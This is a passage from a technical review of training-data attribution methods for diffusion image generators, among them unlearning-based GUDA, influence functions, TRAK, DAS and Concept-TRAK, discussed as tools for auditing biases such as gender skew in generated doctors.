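$$\text{score}_k = \text{ELBO}(x_0\mid c;\theta_D) - \text{ELBO}(x_0\mid c;\theta^{\text{ul}}_{-k})$$

where $c$ is the prompt, if there is one, $\theta_D$ is the original model and $\theta^{\text{ul}}_{-k}$ is the unlearned one. Suppose a picture has an ELBO of −3,200 under the original model, and −3,260, −3,205 and −3,195 under models that have unlearned groups A, B and C. The scores are 60, 5 and −5. Group A contributed most to the picture, B contributed little, and the picture is slightly more likely without C.

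Differences as small as the last two could easily be due to chance. To reduce this chance variation, Murata and colleagues add the same random noise to the image for every model they compare.

The ELBO is lower than the log-likelihood, and the gap can vary between models. If removing a group widens the gap, the group's score is too high. Murata and colleagues checked how much this matters by calculating both quantities for retrained models on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The differences in ELBO and in log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.82 and gave the same top class for 68.3 per cent of images. The top class therefore depends on the measure for almost a third of images, even without any error from unlearning. Some of this discrepancy may come from errors in the log-likelihoods, which are hard to estimate accurately.

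### How the model forgets a group

The two most obvious ways of unlearning both work badly. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a model trained on images of handwritten digits and a small number of T-shirts. T-shirts made up about 0.83 per cent of the model's output, and training it for 50 more steps on the digits alone reduced this only to 0.36 per cent. This training uses only noisy digits, so it hardly changes what the model does with a noisy T-shirt.

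Gradient ascent, the opposite approach, trains the model to make larger errors on the T-shirts. It eliminated the T-shirts but ruined the digits. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far one set of images is from another, rose from 1.2 to 277.

Shi and colleagues' own method, also called ReTrack, eliminated the T-shirts with an FID of only 2.1. GUDA uses a version of it for models without prompts. The forget loss takes an image from the unwanted group, adds noise to get $x_t$, and trains the model towards a new target:

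$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \bar\varepsilon(x_t)\rVert^2\right], \qquad \bar\varepsilon(x_t) = \sum_{r} w_r\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The sum runs over the remaining training images $x_r$. The fraction is the noise that would have turned $x_r$ into $x_t$, and the weight $w_r$ is the probability that $x_r$ was the source:

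$$w_r \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The target now leads the model from a noisy T-shirt to the digits that resemble it most. This is the right target for imitating retraining because a perfectly fitted model predicts the average noise over all the training images that could have produced the noisy picture, and a model retrained without the T-shirts would have only digits to average over.

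The weights fall off so quickly with distance that Murata and colleagues include only the ten nearest remaining images. Using anywhere from 1 to 50 neighbours changed GUDA's top-1 agreement with retraining by less than one percentage point. Murata and colleagues also leave out a factor that would correct for training on noisy versions of the forgotten images instead of the remaining ones. A network flexible enough to fit every target would learn the same predictions with or without this factor, but a real network can't fit every target exactly, so leaving it out can change the predictions.

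A second loss keeps the model from forgetting everything else:

$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D\setminus D_k}\left[\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_{\theta_D}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

GUDA minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{preserve}}$, where $L_{\text{preserve}}$ penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on the remaining images and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some protection of this kind is necessary. When Shi and colleagues dropped the equivalent term from their method, the FID of the digits rose from 2.1 to 14.2.

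Murata and colleagues chose to match the original model's predictions instead of using the ordinary training loss on the remaining data, because this made training more stable. They acknowledge that it pulls the result away from what retraining would produce. This could be a serious drawback for a bias audit, since the original model learned its predictions partly from the group being removed.

### Why text-to-image models need a replacement prompt

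Removing a group from a text-to-image model's training set can also remove every caption of a certain kind. If the group is all the pictures in a style called Abstractionism, no remaining caption describes that style. The forget loss above then has no target, because there are no remaining images with the same caption to average over.

Murata and colleagues replace the caption $c_f$ of the forgotten image with a caption $c_a$ that has the same content but a different style. They then train the model to respond to the old caption as the original model responds to the new one:

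$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_f) - \varepsilon_{\theta_D}(x_t,t,c_a)\rVert^2\right]$$

For a picture of the sea in the Abstractionism style, the replacement might describe the sea as "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading", which describes another style, Artist Sketch. After enough training, a prompt for an abstract sea should produce a sea in one of the remaining styles.

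The program picks the new style at random but favours similar ones. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that encodes images and texts as lists of numbers that can be compared. This preference had little effect on agreement with retraining about the top style, which was 45.6 per cent with it and 44.7 per cent when all remaining styles were equally likely, a difference of three images out of 320. It helped more with the runners-up, raising the overlap between GUDA's three highest-ranked styles and those found by retraining from 33.2 to 40.5 per cent. Deleting the style description without replacing it lowered agreement on the top style to 40.0 per cent.

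### Ten classes of small photographs

Murata and colleagues first tested GUDA on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained a model that takes no prompts on all ten classes, plus ten reference models, each trained without one class. Training each reference model took 2,400 passes through the data, whereas unlearning a class took 20. They then generated 2,048 images with the original model and recorded how often each method's most influential class matched the one found by retraining.

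The table also shows two variations. One scores the retrained models by log-likelihood instead of the ELBO. In the other, 5 per cent of the images in each class are in the wrong group, and the reference models are retrained with the same errors. Agreement is given as a percentage.

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Likelihood as reference | 5% of images in wrong group | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
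| GUDA | 72.7 | 64.5 | 67.3 | 2 hours |
| DAS | 71.6 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 35 hours |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2 | 58.8 | 60.6 | under a minute |
| TRAK | 11.8 | 11.2 | – | 31 hours |
| Retraining | – | – | – | 208 hours |

DAS, a gradient-based method, performed almost as well as GUDA. The gap of 1.1 points is about 23 images and could be due to chance. GUDA has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a seventeenth as long as DAS and a hundredth as long as retraining. TRAK, an older gradient-based method, did little better than guessing.

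CLIP similarity compares the generated picture with the average CLIP encoding of training images from each class. It does well for a method that uses no information about how the model was trained. Its result of 66.2 per cent suggests that much of this task is recognising what a picture shows, since the horse class usually contributes most to a picture of a horse. Finding the source of a gender skew in pictures of doctors would be harder, because the training images that cause it need not look different from other pictures of doctors.

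GUDA's scores were much less useful for identifying the second and third largest contributors than the largest. On average, 1.4 of its three highest-ranked classes were among the top three found by retraining, compared with 0.9 for random guesses.

The highest achievable agreement is also unclear, because Murata and colleagues trained only one reference model for each class. A second set, trained with different random seeds, might have disagreed with the first on many images. If the two sets agreed on only 80 per cent of images, 72.7 per cent would be close to the limit.

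The result depends heavily on the settings for unlearning. With 10 passes through the data instead of 20, agreement fell to 61.0 per cent. Reducing the weight of the forget loss to a tenth lowered it to 52.0 per cent. Replacing the ReTrack loss with one from ESD, a method for erasing concepts, gave 61.9 per cent. DAS is also sensitive to its settings, and one poor choice reduced its agreement to 29.3 per cent. Murata and colleagues could see which settings worked because they had retrained models for comparison. An auditor who uses unlearning to avoid retraining would have to take settings from a smaller experiment without knowing whether they would work on the larger model.

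### Sixteen artistic styles

The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and UnlearnCanvas, a dataset that shows the same 20 kinds of subject in 60 artistic styles, with 400 pictures per style. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all 60 styles and unlearned 16 of them one at a time. For each of the 16, they also fine-tuned a reference model on the other 59 styles. The captions described each style's visual features instead of naming it, so that a method could not succeed just by matching names.

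GUDA agreed with the reference models on the top style for 45.6 per cent of 320 generated images, compared with 33.8 per cent for CLIP similarity. This gap of 38 images is unlikely to be due to chance. Both methods did much better than the 6 per cent expected from guessing, but GUDA still named the wrong style for more than half of the images. Some generated images mixed several styles because the styles share descriptors, which may have made the top style harder to identify. A 2024 method by Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, which unlearns the generated image instead of the data, was no better than guessing.

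Because all the reference models started from the same released version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the experiment measures only how much each style contributed during fine-tuning. Even with Cubism removed from the fine-tuning data, the model may have been trained on Cubist paintings among the web images used for pretraining.

This limitation would matter a great deal in an audit of how Stable Diffusion depicts doctors. The model could already draw doctors before anyone fine-tuned it, so a skew towards men could come almost entirely from the web images it was originally trained on. Fine-tuning reference models from the released version would not show which of those images were responsible. It would suit a narrower question, such as whether a company's own fine-tuning data had made the skew worse.

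For that narrower question, unlearning also saves less time. GUDA took about 9 hours for the 16 styles, compared with 46 hours to train and score the reference models on a single graphics processor. A company with about a dozen data sources could fine-tune a separate model with each source left out, and would not need an approximation.

Repeating the experiment would take more work than running the published code. Murata and colleagues did not release the trained models or the generated images, and their instructions are for fine-tuning on 16 styles instead of the 60 described in the paper.

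### From the likelihood of one image to the share of women

Murata and colleagues did not test demographic groups, and they say that extending the method to such groups would require careful thought about fairness. GUDA also scores groups for one image at a time, so a group can score highly on every picture of a doctor without affecting the share of those doctors who are women.

GUDA's groups cannot overlap, so an auditor interested in both gender and agency would have to split the data into groups such as men from agency A and women from agency A. These two groups' scores might not add up to the effect of removing the whole agency.

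The replacement prompt can also distort the result. Artistic styles have a natural substitute for the missing description. For pictures of women doctors, the corresponding substitute would change "a woman doctor" to "a man doctor", and the model would learn to draw men when the prompt asks for women. Part of any increase in men would then come from the auditor's choice of substitute. If the group is one agency's photographs and their captions just say "a doctor", no replacement is needed because other images still have that caption. But GUDA's text-to-image version was not designed for that case, and the auditor would need a forget loss that averages over the remaining pictures of doctors.

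The unlearned models could still be useful for measuring a global property, though this is inferred from how GUDA works and Murata and colleagues did not test it. An auditor would generate 1,000 pictures of doctors with the original model and 1,000 with each unlearned model, using the same prompts, seeds and guidance scale. A classifier would then estimate the share of women in each set. If the share were 20 per cent originally and 34 per cent after the model unlearned an agency's photographs, the agency's estimated influence would be −14 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. This procedure needs no ELBO, and the main extra work is generating the pictures.

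GUDA's good results on single images do not guarantee that these shares would be accurate, because the preserve loss is likely to make the estimated change too small. Suppose 20 per cent of all the training pictures of doctors show women, but 35 per cent of those that remain without the agency do. When a picture is still almost pure noise, a retrained model would base its prediction on the 35 per cent. The preserve loss trains the unlearned model to repeat the original prediction, which reflects the 20 per cent. The forget loss has the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on the weight of each loss. The ordinary training loss that Shi and colleagues used to protect the remaining data may be a better choice here, because it does not train the model to keep its old proportions.

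Approximate removal can give the wrong answer about a global property. Lin and colleagues calculated each CIFAR-20 class's leave-one-out influence on the Inception Score. The influences from fully retrained models had an LDS of 30.7 per cent. When they fine-tuned the original model on the remaining classes instead of retraining, the LDS was −66.1 per cent, so the estimates tended to rank models in reverse order. Pruning the model before fine-tuning raised the LDS to 27.4 per cent. They did not test GUDA's losses, but their results show that two reasonable ways of removing the same data can lead to opposite conclusions.

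Unlearning can also change a model's biases, whatever data it removes. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods that erase concepts such as objects, celebrities and logos from image generators. It compared pictures from neutral prompts like "a person" with pictures from prompts that specified a gender or ethnicity. To varying degrees, erasing concepts made the neutral pictures more like those of men and white people. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) found that unlearning one concept can also degrade related concepts that the model should have kept. For example, making a model forget George W. Bush also damaged its pictures of Tony Blair.

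These experiments tested concept erasure, and GUDA's method of unlearning training data may have smaller side effects. But they show why an auditor should not attribute every change in an unlearned model to the missing data. If unlearning an agency's photographs also damaged what the model had learned about women doctors from other sources, the auditor would overestimate how much the agency contributed to the share of women.

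Unlearning several random groups of the same size, chosen to have the same mix of doctors as the full training set, could check for side effects. If this also raised the share of women by about 14 points, the agency's result would be weak evidence that its photographs caused the bias. If it changed the share by only 2 or 3 points, the photographs would be a much more likely source, and retraining once without them would be worthwhile.

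## Gradient estimates, tested where the source is known

Unlearning, as Murata and colleagues use it, needs an extra model for every group, so the auditor must choose a manageable number of groups beforehand. Gradient-based methods use only the finished model. They estimate each training image's influence, and the auditor can sort or add up the estimates afterwards. Much of the evidence for methods that trace a single feature of a picture comes from tests where the researchers know, or have good reason to assume, which training images the feature came from.

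### Deriving the influence function

A gradient measures how fast a quantity changes with each of the model's parameters. An influence function combines the gradient of the behaviour with the gradient of a training example, and corrects for the rest of the training data. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions for diffusion models.

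Training minimises the average loss $L$ over $N$ examples, each with a weight of $1/N$. At the minimum, the gradient of $L$ is zero. Now reduce the weight of one example, $x_j$, by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The minimum moves from $\theta$ to $\theta_\varepsilon$, where the gradient of the new loss is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(\theta_\varepsilon, x_j) = 0$$

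The parameters have moved only slightly, so the first term is approximately $H(\theta_\varepsilon - \theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta \approx \varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\theta, x_j).$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/N$ removes the example completely. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of a behaviour $F$ then gives the change in that behaviour:

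$$F(\theta_{D\setminus x_j}) - F(\theta_D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla F^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta, x_j)$$

Influence, defined earlier as the original value minus the value after removal, is this number with its sign reversed.

Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training images, and $F$ is the percentage of men among its generated doctors. One image's loss has the gradient (2, 1), and the average loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives (0.5, 2), and dividing that by the number of images gives the estimated change in the parameters when the image is removed, (0.0005, 0.002). The second parameter moves further because the other images constrain it less. If the gradient of $F$ is (100, −100), the estimated effect of removing the image is a fall of 0.15 percentage points in the share of men. Without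 the Hessian, the estimate would be a rise of 0.1 points, so the correction can change the sign of the estimate as well as its size.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is not true of neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another justification through a distributional analysis, which yields influence functions as a limiting case without assuming a convex loss.

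The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For the face generator with 274 million parameters, it would have about 75 quadrillion entries. TRAK gets around this by multiplying every gradient by a random matrix $P$, which turns it into a much shorter list of numbers. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so gradients that pointed in similar directions still do. TRAK's score for training example $x_i$ and output $z$ is

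$$\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,r_i, \qquad \phi(z) = P^\top\nabla_\theta f(z,\theta).$$

Each row of $\Phi$ is the shortened gradient of one training example, and $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. For a classifier, $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class. The term $r_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong classes, so examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence get little weight.

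The shortened gradients can be reused. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 100,000 training images, TRAK takes about 16 hours on a graphics processor to prepare them, then about a minute to answer each new question.

### Noise, timesteps and images that seem to influence everything

A diffusion model's loss on one image is an average over every possible noise pattern and, usually, 1,000 timesteps. Practical calculations use a small sample of these, so the estimated gradient is noisy. The gradient's length also depends heavily on the timestep.

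Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, showed the consequences with TracIn, which doesn't use a Hessian. TracIn multiplies the gradient of a training example by the gradient of a test example at several saved stages of training and adds up the results. On a model trained on 10,000 paintings, gradients tended to be longest at the noisiest timesteps. Because training picks timesteps at random, some paintings received high scores only because of the timestep at which the model saw them.

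The researchers took 500 paintings with almost no measured influence on a test picture and recalculated their scores at the timestep where each painting's gradient was longest. On average, the paintings rose 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000.

The same few training images can then appear to influence many unrelated pictures. For example, a photograph of a nail on a white background ranked among the top influences on pictures of both a red building and a bottle. In the top-ten lists for 16 test faces, only 31 per cent of the entries were distinct. Dividing each gradient by its length raised this to 96 per cent.

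This correction also helped in a test where the sources were known, using a model trained on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. The original method traced generated zeros to the training zeros, but it often ranked zeros as the main influences on generated aeroplanes too, which was worse than random guessing. The corrected version traced both kinds of picture successfully.

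In a bias audit, averaging scores over a thousand generated images of doctors would not remove a training image that ranks highly for all of them. The correction does remove it, but it also drops the length of the gradient, which is part of the original formula. The corrected scores may therefore rank images well, but they cannot be read as percentage points of change.

### Alternatives to the diffusion loss

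TRAK can be applied to a diffusion model by replacing the classifier's output with the diffusion loss. The D-TRAK paper reports that other functions gave better results than the loss, although there was no theoretical reason to choose them. One was the squared norm of the predicted noise, $\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, which does not depend on the true noise.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, explain why the loss can mislead. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true noise, so a model's predictions can change a lot without changing the loss. Suppose the true noise at one pixel is 3, the original model predicts 2 and a model retrained without some image predicts 4. Both have a squared error of 1, so the change in loss is zero. D-TRAK's function uses the squared prediction instead, which goes from 4 to 16, so it does register the change. But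 it reduces the whole prediction to one number, so it would miss a change from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Their own method, DAS, estimates the difference between the two predictions directly:

$$\text{DAS}_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\left[\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \varepsilon_{\theta_{\setminus i}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\theta_{\setminus i}$ is the model without training image $i$. As with influence functions, a linear approximation stands in for retraining. In the pixel example, the score is 4.

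This definition is useful for finding which training images affected a generated image, but it is awkward for a bias audit. A squared difference is never negative, so the score measures how much a training image changed the model's predictions, but not whether it pushed them towards men or women.

### Approximating the Hessian layer by layer

Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues keep the original diffusion loss but improve the approximation of the Hessian. They first replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their current values, but does not approximate the squared error. TRAK's matrix depends on a stronger assumption, about the loss as well as the network.

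The new matrix is as large as the Hessian, so they approximate it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block with two small matrices:

$$H_l \approx A_l \otimes B_l, \qquad (A_l\otimes B_l)^{-1} = A_l^{-1}\otimes B_l^{-1}$$

$A_l$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $B_l$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. Inverting the block only requires inverting these two factors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block would have a trillion entries, while each factor has a million.

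All these methods add a small number, called damping, to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. TRAK and D-TRAK can fail if this number is too small, and tuning it requires many retrained models. K-FAC influence worked with almost any sufficiently small value, and it predicted changes in loss after retraining better than TRAK or D-TRAK did.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) combines K-FAC with a direct comparison of predictions, as in DAS, and uses the same noise for the generated image and every training image. It also trains a small network to reproduce the resulting rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. This network attributes a picture in milliseconds, so it is practical to score thousands of generated pictures of doctors. But each score still applies to one whole picture and,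 as with DAS, doesn't show the direction of a training image's influence.

### Asking about one concept in a picture

A generated doctor has a white coat, a background, a pose and an apparent gender, each perhaps learned from different training images. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, try to separate these sources. They start from the probability that a concept $c^*$ appears in the model's pictures:

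$$p_\theta(c^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{sample}}}\left[p(c^*\mid x)\right]$$

If the concept is "woman" and the sample is every image the model generates for "a doctor", this quantity is the share of women in those images, which is the global property a bias audit needs. Its gradient is hard to estimate reliably, so the researchers use a loss based on the guidance direction instead.

Take the prompts "pencil drawing of Pikachu", written $c$, and "pencil drawing", written $c_-$. The model predicts slightly different noise for each, and the difference shows how the word "Pikachu" pushes the picture. The concept loss is

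$$L_{\text{concept}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \text{sg}\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t;c) + \lambda(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t;c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t;c_-))\big] - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t;c)\rVert^2\right]$$

where sg means that the calculation treats the expression in brackets as a fixed target. Reducing this loss would move the model's prediction further in the Pikachu direction.

The second loss concerns a training image $x_i$. At each noisy stage, the model has a best guess $\hat x_0$ of the finished picture, and this loss pushes the prediction in the direction that brings the guess closer to the training image:

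$$L_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \text{sg}\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t;c) + \lambda_t\nabla_{x_t}\lVert \hat x_0 - x_i\rVert^2\big] - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t;c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Concept-TRAK uses the gradients of the two losses in the influence formula, with TRAK's projection. A training image scores highly if changing the parameters to make the model more likely to produce it would also make the concept more prominent. To reduce noise, the method runs a deterministic version of the generation process backwards from each training image and scales every gradient to the same length.

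These substitutions weaken the link between an image's score and the effect of removing it. The influence function's derivation requires the gradient of the loss the model was trained on, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is a different loss. A high score therefore means that an image and a concept pull the model in similar directions, but it doesn't establish whether the concept would fade without the image.

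The auditor can trace a concept as it appears in one picture (local attribution) or in general (global attribution). Local attribution uses noisy images that come from the same starting noise as the picture, while global attribution uses fresh noise. For "dog" in a picture of a bulldog-like dog, local attribution returned training images that looked like bulldogs.

A bias audit needs to explain why a model draws men when the prompt "a doctor" says nothing about gender. A variant in the paper's appendix replaces the guidance direction with the gradient of a classifier. An auditor could use it with the prompt "a doctor" to find which training images push the result towards what a gender classifier labels as a man. The paper does not report an experiment of this kind. The variant fits the audit better than comparing "a male doctor" with "a doctor", which would rank the images that help the model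 draw a man when the prompt asks for one.

Other methods attribute finer features. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Data Attribution*, learn how much each part of the network should count in a gradient comparison, which lets them attribute subject and style separately. *DoTA* (2026), motivated partly by bias detection and auditing, uses no gradients. It encodes the meaning, structure and style of images separately, discards training images whose distribution is far from that of the generated ones, and calculates Shapley values for the rest. Each value is the average amount an image adds to a subset's resemblance to the generated pictures, so it measures resemblance rather than influence.

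### Red triangles and smiling men with glasses

Park, Lai and colleagues built a test in which the source of each feature is clear. They trained a small diffusion model on 10,000 pictures of blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, with no red triangles. The model still learned to draw red triangles on request. It must have learned the shape from the blue triangles and the colour from the red circles.

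They then generated red triangles and checked the ten training images that each method ranked highest. The shape score is the proportion of these that show a triangle, and the colour score is the proportion that are red. They repeated the test on CelebA-HQ portraits after removing every smiling man with glasses. The table gives the results for the two unseen combinations.

| Method | Triangle | Red | Average | Glasses | Male | Smiling | Average |
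|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

DAS and D-TRAK returned only blue triangles, so they found the source of the shape but not of the colour. They found both when the combination was in the training set. On familiar combinations of facial features, DAS scored 0.96, slightly better than Concept-TRAK's 0.92.

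The gap on unseen combinations arises because DAS produces one list per picture, whereas Concept-TRAK produces a separate list for each feature. No training image is both red and a triangle, so each image in a single list can match at most one of the two features, and the list cannot average more than 0.50. For the portraits, each training image can have at most two of the three features, so the maximum is 0.67. DAS reached the maximum in both tests. The results show that one list cannot fully trace several features at once, and Park, Lai and colleagues caution against reading them as a criticism of methods designed for whole images.

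They may also not have tested DAS in its original form. They describe it as using the absolute size of the noise prediction, while the DAS paper compares the predictions of two models.

The scoring is also lenient because it counts any red training image as a correct source of red, so a program that searched for red pictures would get a perfect score. A method that fails is probably missing something, but passing does not show that the red images a method chose had more influence than the others.

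*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* repeats the shapes test with a newer method that averages about 93 per cent. The method feeds the network the same noisy image with two prompts that differ in one feature, and records how the internal activations diverge during generation. Training images score highly if their records resemble that of the generated picture. This comparison does not estimate the effect of deleting an image and retraining either.

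### Averaging over many pictures

For global attribution, the older methods can average their gradients over many generated pictures. If every picture shows a man but only some have glasses or a smile, averaging partly cancels out the effects of glasses and smiles. Park, Lai and colleagues generated 256 pictures that shared one feature and varied at random in the others. On the portraits, DAS, D-TRAK and Concept-TRAK all scored 1.00. On the shapes, DAS scored 0.85, D-TRAK 1.00 and Concept-TRAK 0.95.

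Lin, Lu and colleagues found that adding up scores for individual images does not identify who contributed to a global property, which seems to conflict with this result. But they checked whether the scores predicted the behaviour of retrained models, whereas this test only checks whether the highest-scoring images contain the feature.

Averaging also worked much worse when the pictures had two things in common. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw cats and dogs as graffiti or stained glass, then ranked 100,000 images from LAION, the web collection the model was trained on. They used another AI model to check whether the top ten showed the right animal or style. After averaging over 256 pictures per prompt, DAS scored 0.93 for style and 0.00 for the animal. Concept-TRAK scored 0.95 and 1.00. Pictures of doctors have white coats and hospital rooms in common as well as men, so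 they would probably pose the same problem for the older methods.

Concept-TRAK had more trouble with rare and similar concepts. In single pictures of big cats and house cats, it scored 0.93 for "cat" but only 0.19 for "jaguar", for which it sometimes returned tigers. Park, Lai and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to draw jaguars partly from other big cats. The tigers would then be a real source, but they could also be a mistake. The 100,000 candidates were only a small part of LAION, so the best sources may not have been among them.

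### Planting the source

The source of a generated image is more certain if researchers added it to the training data themselves. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, built a benchmark called Attribution by Customization. They trained Stable Diffusion further on either one photograph of an object or a small set of pictures in one style, about seven on average, and linked the object or style to a new word, V\*. They then generated pictures from prompts such as "The V\* cat groomed itself meticulously". A good attribution method should rank the added pictures above random images from the original training set. Training each model takes about six minutes, and the benchmark covers more than 18,000 models and 4 million generated images.

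Wang, Efros and colleagues call the result a noisy ground truth, because the original training images also shape every picture. The model learned from those images what cats look like and how they groom themselves before it was trained on the planted photograph, and the benchmark does not show which of them mattered. The planted pictures also have an unusually strong and traceable effect, because they come last in training and have their own word, and because the researchers excluded kinds of object that the customised models failed to reproduce faithfully. A skew towards male doctors may come from a weak tendency across a huge number of ordinary photographs, which is much harder to find.

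Park, Lai and colleagues made the benchmark harder to interpret by keeping the model's parameters fixed and learning only the list of numbers that represents the new word. The planted pictures therefore affected the word but not the network, yet a method scores well by ranking them first. The test measures whether a method can match a concept to the pictures that define it. This is useful, but influence functions estimate a different effect, which is how the network would change if pictures were left out of training.

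On 48 pictures from this version, TRAK placed the planted images in its top ten only 4 per cent of the time, and Concept-TRAK 96 per cent. When the researchers added Concept-TRAK's components one at a time, the two new losses raised the figure to 34 per cent, running generation backwards raised it to 56 per cent, and scaling the gradients to equal length raised it to 96 per cent. The largest gain thus came from scaling, the same kind of correction that Xie and colleagues had proposed, and not from focusing on a concept. After averaging over 256 pictures, DAS and D-TRAK scored about 0.89, almost the same as Concept-TRAK's 0.91.

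### Searching for the sources of unsafe pictures and distorted hands

The appendix to *Concept-TRAK* includes case studies with global attribution on Stable Diffusion. To look for the sources of nudity, Park, Lai and colleagues compared a prompt for a naked person with the prompt "person". For violence, they compared a list of words including "bloody", "gore", "zombie" and "skull" with an empty prompt. To debug the model's drawings of hands, they compared "distorted hands" and "amputated fingers" with a description of realistic hands. They also swapped the two descriptions to find the training images that support realistic hands.

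In each case the method returned the training images that scored highest for the concept, and the paper shows a selection. It does not report how many of the retrieved images were unsafe or showed distorted hands. In a similar search for the Simpsons, some results showed other cartoon characters. The violence search is especially broad, since a harmless Halloween photograph could match "zombie" and "skull" without having contributed to the model's depictions of gore.

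Even a perfect list of unsafe images would not show that deleting them makes the model safer, and the researchers did not retrain the model to find out. In discussing evaluation, they point out that a model can reproduce a concept from a small number of examples, so removing many of them may have little effect until only a few are left, when the effect may be sharp.

The prompts also ask for the unsafe content explicitly. The images from which the model learned to draw naked people only partly explain why it sometimes produces nudity for harmless prompts. It may have learned from other images to associate nudity with innocent words, and comparing "naked person" with "person" is not designed to find those images.

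### Combinations that were never in the training data

The experiments with red triangles and smiling men with glasses are also relevant to deciding which data a developer should remove. In both, the researchers deleted every example of the combination before training, but the model could still produce it. They continued training until classifiers recognised the unseen combination in 99 per cent of the generated shapes and 95 per cent of the generated faces.

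Suppose a developer wants to stop a generator from drawing a particular politician in violent scenes, and deletes every such picture from the training set. If thousands of ordinary portraits of the politician and thousands of violent scenes with other people remain, the model may still be able to combine them. Leave-one-group-out retraining would then correctly show that the deleted pictures had little influence, because the model's ability comes from the portraits and the other violent scenes.

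The same applies to bias. A model trained on images of women and of surgeons, but none of a woman surgeon, may well draw one when prompted to. The difference is that this ability is weak evidence of how often the model will draw a woman for the prompt "a surgeon". Deleting a combination from the training data can therefore shift the proportions for a neutral prompt, even if the model can still produce the combination on request.

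It is uncertain how readily large text-to-image models recombine features. The test models were small and received each feature as a separate label, which makes recombination easier than it would be with untidy web captions. Park, Lai and colleagues found that deleting the labels from some training examples, as is usually done to prepare a model for guidance, severely harmed the models' ability to combine features, so they left that step out. On the other hand, Stable Diffusion can draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, presumably without a photograph of one in its training data.

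A developer who wants to rule out a combination by changing the data may have to remove every training image that has one of its components. Without any red pictures, the small model could hardly have learned to draw red triangles, but it could not have learned to draw red circles either.

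## How far attribution scores can be trusted

One way to test an attribution method is to delete the training images it ranks highest for a generated picture, retrain the model and check whether the model still produces that picture. Joan Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI ran this test on eight methods, including their own, MUCS, in *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew*. The best methods did well, unlike the weak scores for demographic diversity, but the test measures effects on individual pictures, not on proportions.

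### Removing the top-ranked images and retraining

Serrà and colleagues trained a diffusion model and generated 20 pictures with it. For each picture, the attribution method selected the 2 per cent of training images it ranked most influential (1,000 images for CIFAR-10). The researchers removed all 20 selections from the training data, retrained the model from scratch and generated the 20 pictures again from the same seeds. They did this six times per method on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, the artworks of ArtBench-10 and the captioned photographs of MS-COCO. This gave 120 pairs of pictures for each method and dataset.

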